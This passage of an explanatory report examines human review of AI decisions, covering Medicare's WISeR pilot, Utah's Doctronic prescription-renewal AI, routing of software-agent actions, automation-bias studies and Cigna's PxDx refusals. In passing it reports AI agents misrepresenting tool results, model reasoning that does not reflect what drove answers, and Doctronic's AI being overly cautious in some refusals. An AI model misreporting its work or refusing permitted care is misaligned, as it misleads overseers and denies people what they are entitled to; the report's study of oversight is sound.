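In WISeR, only refusals have to go to a clinician. This makes sense if the main worry is that patients will lose care they need, but it does little to catch wasteful treatment that the software approves. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company may also dismiss an incomplete request, such as one with an invalid patient number, without anyone considering whether the treatment is necessary.

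The pilot also exempts providers with good records. Since July 2026, a provider who has made at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved can skip the process for at least a year. Companies may set a lower approval threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, a notice from the company that handles Washington state, sets it at 80%. To recheck an exempt provider, a company may ask for documents no more than ten times a year. That sample is so small that even if all ten files were in order, as many as a quarter of the provider's other claims could plausibly fail the criteria.

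The companies are paid from the savings, which complicates the clinician's job. For each refusal that stands, a company earns 25% of what Medicare typically spends on the service, before adjustments. Refusing a procedure that usually costs $2,000 could earn it up to $500. The company loses the money if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, but keeps it if nobody contests a wrong refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists some limits on this incentive: the company bears the cost of every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, remains concerned, citing a CMS document under which low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

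Records EFF obtained show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, or over 300 each working day between them. Virtix refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, approvals rose from 62% to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that EFF cites in its complaint and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) summarises. If those figures are right, reviewers reversed more than half of the initial refusals. The software may have refused too readily, or doctors may have sent in documents missing from the original requests.

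Review also took longer than planned. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, by Hanson, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. In February, CMS told New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. The contractor accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically in the meantime.

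The best evidence on what happened to care is *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026). Researchers compared health records from the six pilot states with trends elsewhere. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The figures also include the effect of having to ask permission at all, which may have deterred some doctors from proposing a treatment. They are therefore weak evidence of how well the clinicians reviewed refusals.

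WISeR's future is uncertain. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that left it running expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, is designed to reduce human review in stages. Doctronic's AI handles 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from starting a new prescription, changing a treatment plan or renewing controlled substances. These exclusions keep the riskiest cases away from the system. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions,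 but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

In the first phase, a doctor must authorise every renewal. Later the AI is supposed to act alone, and doctors will check some of its decisions afterwards. Accounts differ on when the change comes. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the change after the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

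The difference matters because the pilot covers about 190 drugs. A batch of 250 patients spread across all of them would provide little evidence about any one drug. A batch of 250 in each class would be much better, though even if a batch contained no errors, the true error rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because no second doctor checked the cases the first had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the state has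 begun an independent review.

Disagreement isn't the same as error, but suppose the remaining 3% of recommendations were all wrong. If a review costs $20 and catches 60% of errors, checking every renewal would be worthwhile if a wrong one did more than about $1,100 of harm on average. An unnecessary month of a mild drug probably does much less harm than that, while a missed drug interaction could do far more. This suggests ending full review for some drugs well before others.

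In the other 28% of cases, the AI did not recommend renewal. Doctors thought this was right in 69% of these cases and "overly cautious" in the rest. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but it could let through some of the cases doctors agreed should not be renewed automatically.

The state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the results show how the AI performs as an adviser to doctors, and the plan to let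 it act alone remains untested. The state has nonetheless widened the experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and two health systems that have signed on.

### Sorting the actions of software agents

A company that uses software agents has to route actions instead of cases, and there may be hundreds in an hour. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, so a company should save its approval requests for the few actions that matter most. It can rarely estimate the chance of error for each action. But it usually knows beforehand whether someone could undo the action, and which data, money and systems the agent can reach. It might sort them like this:

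| Example | Can someone undo it? | What the agent can reach | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests on a copy of the data | Yes | Its own workspace | Automatic |
| Correct one customer's address, keeping the old one on file | Yes | A single live record | Automatic, with sampled review |
| Delete 4,000 customer records, or email every customer | Only partly, or not at all | Live data, or people outside the company | One approval |
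| Pay a large sum to a new supplier, or delete the backups | Often not | Money, or the means of recovery | Two approvals |

An action that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous when combined with another permission. Reading a customer file changes nothing, but an agent that can also send messages outside the company could leak it, and nobody can undo a leak. The company therefore has to consider everything the agent can reach, as well as the current command. It also needs to limit the daily total as well as each action, because deleting 4,000 records one at a time does the same damage as deleting them together.

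Separate software, not the agent, should decide which row an action belongs in. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes call a real tool with the wrong settings, or misrepresent what a tool returned. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy would class a deletion as harmless and proceed without asking. The software should check the actual command and its target, and hold anything it does not recognise.

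A company can also reduce the number of approvals by making more actions reversible. If the database keeps deleted records for thirty days, a mistaken deletion might cost $100 to repair instead of doing $5,000 of harm. On the earlier figures, the threshold for review would then rise from 0.67% to 33%, and most deletions could go ahead with only sampled checks, provided the agent could not erase the kept records.

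## How often reviewers catch wrong outputs

The cost formula assumed that Dr Menon catches 60% of wrong refusals and showed that his false overrides could cost more than his time. Whether review improves accuracy depends on how often reviewers catch wrong outputs, how often they override correct ones, and how often the system is wrong.

### The error rate after review

Let *e* be the AI system's error rate, *s* the catch rate (the *c* of the cost formula) and *f* the false override rate. After review, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed and the right outputs that the reviewer spoiled. As a share of all decisions they come to

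*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the insurer's system recommends 10,000 refusals and 2% of them are wrong. Menon reviews them all, catches 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 3% of the right ones.

| | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong outputs | 200 | 80 |
| 9,800 right outputs | 0 | 294 |
| All 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 374 (3.74%) |

Of Menon's 414 overrides, 120 (29%) correct an error and 294 introduce one, so the decisions are less accurate after his review than before it. He leaves 97% of the right outputs alone, but there are 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so overriding even 3% of them adds many errors.

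Review adds as many errors as it fixes when *f* = *es* ÷ (1 − *e*), which is about 1.2% here. This limit falls as systems improve. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, Menon could wrongly change up to 6.7% of its right outputs before he added more errors than he fixed. At an error rate of 0.5%, he could change only 0.3%. A reviewer who improved the outputs of last year's model may therefore make the outputs of a more accurate model worse, even if he works the same way.

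The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the reviewer sees all of them, and that a caught error is replaced with the right answer. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another therefore doesn't count as having caught the error. The formula also uses average rates, although a reviewer will probably catch more of the obvious mistakes than the subtle ones.

Most importantly, it counts all errors equally. On the earlier figures, a wrong refusal does $5,000 of harm and an unnecessary scan costs the insurer $500. Menon's review prevents $600,000 of harm and causes $147,000, so it is well worth having even though it nearly doubles the number of errors. The balance would be different if his overrides exposed patients to a risky operation.

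### Experiments with known errors

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care doctors each edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% thought them safe to use. With a catch rate of about one in three, the break-even false override rate in Menon's example would fall from 1.2% to 0.7%.

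Radiologists had shown a similar weakness two years earlier. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did considerably better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so they were wrong more often than right.

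AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a newer study in which the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked less at these cases. The AI's output seems to have affected where they searched as well as how they interpreted what they saw. If so, telling reviewers to be sceptical may not help much, because they could still miss cancers in areas they don't look at.

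The effect also appears when doctors can choose whether to consult the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult a version with errors planted by the researchers in three of the six cases. The second group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the first, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

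That average covers all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some of the second group may never have seen the errors. But the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may be help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. The trial shows that doctors did worse when some of the advice was wrong, but it does not measure how often they caught the errors.

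Reviewers can agree with a wrong output without deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, all of them difficult cases. The doctors saw an AI system's suggestions in some consultations, while in the others the system ran unseen in the background. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The difference could be due to chance, and one author works for the system's maker. But the 38.8% figure suggests that much of the agreement came from cases that mislead both people and software, so reviewers may be least able to help in the cases where the system fails.

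Ruth Adler's case is different because the software failed on a fax that any doctor could have read. Human review is more useful against mistakes like this, if the reviewer opens the file.

Reviewers also tend to misjudge how well they are checking. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. They missed them because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, or misread evidence that did reveal it. A wrong refusal is also a silent defect, because the refusal letter looks the same whether or not the decision is correct.

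*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less than the right ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly kept to their own judgement and relied little on AI advice. So catch rates vary a lot with the people and the task, and a figure from one profession is a poor guide to another.

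### False overrides

The formula shows that changing right outputs to wrong ones can matter more than missing errors, though experiments on automation bias tend to concentrate on missed errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments in which they diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. They rejected the AI's answer in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104. In another 33 cases, a clinician's correct first diagnosis matched the AI's, but the clinician then changed it to a wrong one.

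Those last 33 cases alone put the false override rate at 2.5% or higher, about twice the break-even rate in Menon's example. The ear clinicians were still much more accurate with the AI. After seeing its answers, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones.

Doctors can also rely too little on a good system. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved. Urging reviewers to challenge the system more could therefore backfire, because it would raise the catch rate but probably also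 the false override rate.

### A person and AI together, or AI alone

Whether AI and a person work well together depends on the alternative. A hospital considering an AI tool for its doctors should compare the pair with doctors alone, while an insurer considering having a doctor review an AI system's outputs should compare the pair with the AI alone. The two comparisons tend to give opposite answers.

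The survey of more than a hundred studies mentioned earlier was a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks scored in different ways could be compared. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports its finding that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was the stronger partner, but better than the person alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger.

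Most of those experiments used older software that sorted cases into categories, but newer results show the same problem with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The studies from 2022 and 2023 had given some reason to hope that the problem would fade, since they showed no overall effect in either direction (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

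The second figure is less secure than the first. It rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the authors checked just 30 papers at each stage. The results differ so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know beforehand which partner is better. But the same pattern has appeared in two largely separate sets of studies. In the newer set, the AI alone clearly outperformed people alone at decision tasks, which are what most human review involves.

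The formula helps explain the pattern. A weak AI makes many errors, so a competent person can correct enough of them to outweigh some false overrides. When the AI is strong, its errors are few and often hard to see, so the person is usually wrong when the two disagree.

Some studies find that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Working with the AI model GPT-4o raised their performance by an average of 24 percentage points, and they also beat GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated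 85% of AI drafts revised by a doctor earned a high score, against 65% of texts by doctors alone and 53% of texts by AI alone.

*Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that human-in-the-loop systems outperform both AI and clinicians across medicine. It is a narrative review that pooled no data, so it is much weaker evidence on this point than either meta-analysis.

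Success seems to depend partly on the kind of task. Someone revising a letter can keep the good paragraphs and fix the rest, but someone reviewing a refusal can only leave it or reverse it. *Confirmation bias* notes that the 2024 analysis found gains in creating content and losses in making decisions. How people and AI divide the work also seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, but they caution that this part of their analysis cannot establish causes.

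Reviewers probably also help more when they have information the system lacks. In most of these experiments, the person and the AI get the same written case, so the person has little chance to add facts. A doctor who telephones Adler's physiotherapist could improve on a system that reads files better than any doctor. When Menon reads only the software's four-word summary, he has none of these advantages. He makes a yes-or-no decision, repeats a judgement the software has already made, and has less information than it had.

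Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This would avoid many false overrides, but it depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated.

### Judging before seeing the output

If reviewers reach their own conclusion first, the system can't influence it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that forced people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance on AI. People liked these designs less than easier ones, which may be why such designs aren't more common.

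*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the best medical test, randomly assigned 70 American doctors either to see the AI's opinion from the start or to commit to their own first. Overall, the doctors who saw it from the start scored 85% and the others 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, who scored 75%. The AI alone scored highest, at 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract, though not significantly higher than the doctors who used it.

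This trial shows that relying on the AI helps when it is usually right. It included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence on whether judging first helps people catch them. In the group that judged first, the doctors pasted their answers into the AI system, and its analysis, which was meant to be independent, then appeared to follow theirs despite explicit instructions. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to hide the reviewer's answer from the system as well as the system's from the reviewer.

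### Showing uncertainty

Of the remedies here, warning reviewers about doubtful cases has the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

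The researchers produced the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models other than ChatGPT. The doctors in effect received a second opinion, and the benefit may have come more from that than from the display of uncertainty. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them worked. A light of this kind would not have helped Adler if the other models had been given the same faulty text from her fax, because they would probably all have agreed that her file contained no record of physiotherapy.

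Redesigning the screen without adding such a check may help less. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Faster review could still save an organisation money, as long as nobody takes the reviewers' confidence as evidence that they are catching more errors.

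### Explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

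The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses offer little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. The model itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), which may account for part of the gain. The researchers found no significant effect of the reasoning when they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, though this excluded cases where the reasoning could have helped most.

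Radiologists did worse with the list of five, adopting the top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. A list of alternatives looks like careful medical reasoning, so it may have reassured them that someone had already considered the other possibilities. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

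### Training and experience

Nobody yet knows how much training in AI helps. All the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had completed 20 hours of it, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Such training is therefore not enough, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation because all 60 participants had training.

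There is better evidence that expertise in the subject itself helps. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the research, also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. An insurer should probably choose a back specialist without a course in AI over a general physician with one to review Adler's scan.

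### A second reviewer

No trial appears to have measured what a second human reviewer adds when the first is checking AI output. (MASAI changed the number of readers and introduced AI at the same time, so it can't separate the two.) The formula at least shows that the result depends on who has the power to override. Suppose a colleague has the same rates as Menon, and that their mistakes are independent:

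| Arrangement | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Menon alone | 120 | 294 | 374 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 168 | 579 | 611 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 72 | 9 | 137 |

If either doctor can override the AI, they catch more errors but also wrongly override far more correct outputs. Requiring both to agree catches fewer errors but eliminates almost all the false overrides, and it is the only arrangement in the table that improves on the AI alone. It need not add much work, because the second doctor has to read only the 414 cases that Menon wants to change, not all 10,000.

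Real reviewers would gain less because their mistakes would overlap. Requiring agreement also isn't right for every decision. If a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, Menon alone prevents more harm than the cautious pair, even though he makes more mistakes.

### Why routine work may differ

Most of these experiments had a much higher error rate than reviewers would meet in practice. Wrong outputs made up 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study, 30% of the mammograms after the first ten in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and half of the cases in Qazi and colleagues' trials. At an error rate of 2%, Menon would see one wrong output in every 50 files. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research which found that people watching for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and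 the watch gets longer.

A run of correct outputs can also make checking seem less worthwhile. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their coding experiment, and one said they examined the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Several realised they had been checking too little only when an output went against their expectations. One of them had found that an article the AI cited did not exist. In routine work, an error may come only after fifty correct outputs.

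Experience on the job may not correct this. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had labelled as more or less sensitive to a drug. All the patients were equally sensitive, and the doctors saw the result of each treatment, but they still struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. Menon would have even less to learn from, because he seldom finds out what happened to the patients whose scans he refused.

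Participants in experiments also tend to have more time. Qazi and colleagues' first trial allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial took more than ten. Reviewers with a queue to clear may not get that long. Mistakes in AI drafts can also leave doctors with extra editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. A doctor in a hurry therefore has a reason to accept a draft that is nearly right.

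Some differences between laboratory studies and practice favor reviewers in practice. Doctors treating real patients have a stronger reason to be careful, and they can examine the patient, ask a colleague or request another document. The errors planted in studies may be harder to spot than the ones that systems actually make. Reviewers who expect few errors may also override fewer correct outputs. The rarity of errors and the shortage of time in practice suggest that laboratory catch rates are too high, but not every laboratory rate necessarily is.

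Warnings are also less useful when errors are rare, because a larger share of them are false alarms, for the same reason that most of Menon's overrides were mistaken. *RadCoT*, which tested software for finding mistakes in radiology reports, cautions that a test set with many errors can make such a tool look more useful than it would be in practice.

Planners may nevertheless assume high catch rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on payments in the main US food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tests rates of 60% and 100%. Its reviewers have an easier job than Menon, because flags show them where to look. But even its lowest figure, 60%, is nearly twice the catch rate that Biro and colleagues measured.

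An organisation that wants its own figure has to re-read many cases to find enough wrong outputs. If the insurer re-reads 1,000 of Menon's cases and the system is wrong 2% of the time, it will find about 20 wrong outputs. If Menon caught 12 of them, his true catch rate could still plausibly be anything from 36% to 81%. The insurer can get more examples by placing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among real cases. False overrides take much less work to count, because the insurer only has to check the cases Menon changed.

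## When approval becomes a formality

A reviewer who catches most planted errors in a trial may catch almost none at work, because the job may leave no room for judgement. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which came out of a collaboration between Duke Health in the United States and Erasmus MC, a Dutch hospital. They argue that a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician has:

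- an understanding of how the system works;
- enough time to check what it produces;
- the authority to disagree with it; and
- a practical way to step in.

They want hospitals to provide these conditions from a system's purchase to its retirement, rather than rely on each clinician's vigilance. One condition cannot make up for another. Dr Menon would know as little about Ruth Adler's physiotherapy with a free afternoon and no access to her file as he would with the file and two seconds to read it.

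### Knowledge and the ability to intervene

Menon needs to know where the software tends to fail, but not how a neural network works. If nobody has told him that it cannot read faxed attachments, he has no reason to open page 31. A short list of known faults, updated with each new version, would help him more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

Some faults can't be seen in a single case. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and several co-authors (2026) call human-in-the-loop oversight of medical AI more symbolic than protective, partly because a single reviewer can miss harms that fall on particular groups of patients. Suppose the software refused scans more often when an interpreter had helped take the patient's history. Each refusal might look reasonable to Menon, and only a comparison of many cases would reveal the pattern.

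An explanation written by the AI may not fill the gap. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), which uses policing as its main example, cites research showing that a language model's written reasoning often does not reflect what determined its answer. A police officer who reads an AI-written risk summary therefore cannot tell whether the stated grounds are the real ones. The paper also cites experiments on 19 language models with nearly 77,000 people, in which techniques that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

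*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, suggests that clinicians using a software agent may also need to know what it has already done, what it plans to do next, and when it will stop or ask for help.

A reviewer may be unable to intervene effectively even with a stop button. An engineer who halts an agent halfway through moving customer records may leave half of them in each database, which could be worse than letting it finish. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical problems, lists conditions much like the Duke and Erasmus ones, but adds "an effective alternative". The engineer needs a way to restore the old database, and Menon needs a way to get missing documents before the decision is due.

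Reviewers can also lose the skill to intervene. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" that Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. If Menon reads only summaries for two years, he will probably be slower and less reliable when he has to work through a forty-page file.

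### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about how long reviewers spend on cases concerns PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which the US insurer Cigna uses to check bills after treatment. Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the two match under Cigna's coverage policy, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a company doctor, called a medical director, who can sign the refusal.

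In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." Internal documents showed that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor had refused about 60,000 in a single month.

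Simple multiplication shows how little review these figures allow:

| Refusals | Time on each | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 in two months, by all the doctors | 1.2 seconds | 100 hours |
| The same 300,000 | 5 minutes | 25,000 hours |
| 60,000 in one month, by one doctor | 1.2 seconds | 20 hours |
| The same 60,000 | 30 seconds | 500 hours |
| The same 60,000 | 5 minutes | 5,000 hours |

A full-time doctor works roughly 160 hours a month, so spending five minutes on each of the 60,000 claims would have taken about 31 doctors.

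Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, the company says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved a refusal only if they agreed with it. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna also said that a physician reviews mismatched claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

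The volume of refusals is a problem for Cigna even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong. A doctor who did nothing else in a 160-hour month would have had 9.6 seconds for each of 60,000 claims. If comparing two codes with a policy took 30 seconds, as it might, one month's refusals would have needed about three doctors. This argument depends on the count, which comes from an internal spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the spreadsheet's figures were total refusals, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

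In a press release, Cigna (2023) also said that PxDx is software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label matters little to the quality of the review, because a doctor who signs whatever the software proposes contributes no judgement, whether the software is a large language model or a list of codes.

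A better defence is that these decisions need very little judgement. Cigna says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and lets physicians resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. The review comes after treatment, so it cannot deny anyone care. A doctor could perhaps judge the rule once and apply it to fifty claims with the same mismatch. But that doctor would be approving a coverage rule, and the patients' plans had promised that a doctor would decide each patient's own claim.

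The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, shows what a code comparison can miss. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by the medical director who refused 60,000 claims that month. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

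More time would not necessarily have helped the first doctor. Former employees said that medical directors saw no patient records in PxDx cases. If so, the doctor could have studied van Terheyden's codes for an hour without finding the reason for the test. The second doctor apparently had the records and still reached the wrong answer, so access to them was not enough either.

Few patients go as far as van Terheyden did. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Appeals seem to have succeeded often, since Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that a congressional committee chair wrote to Cigna about their high success rate.

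### What the court has decided about Cigna

On 31 March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the lawsuit to continue. Judges at this stage assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors spent on each claim.

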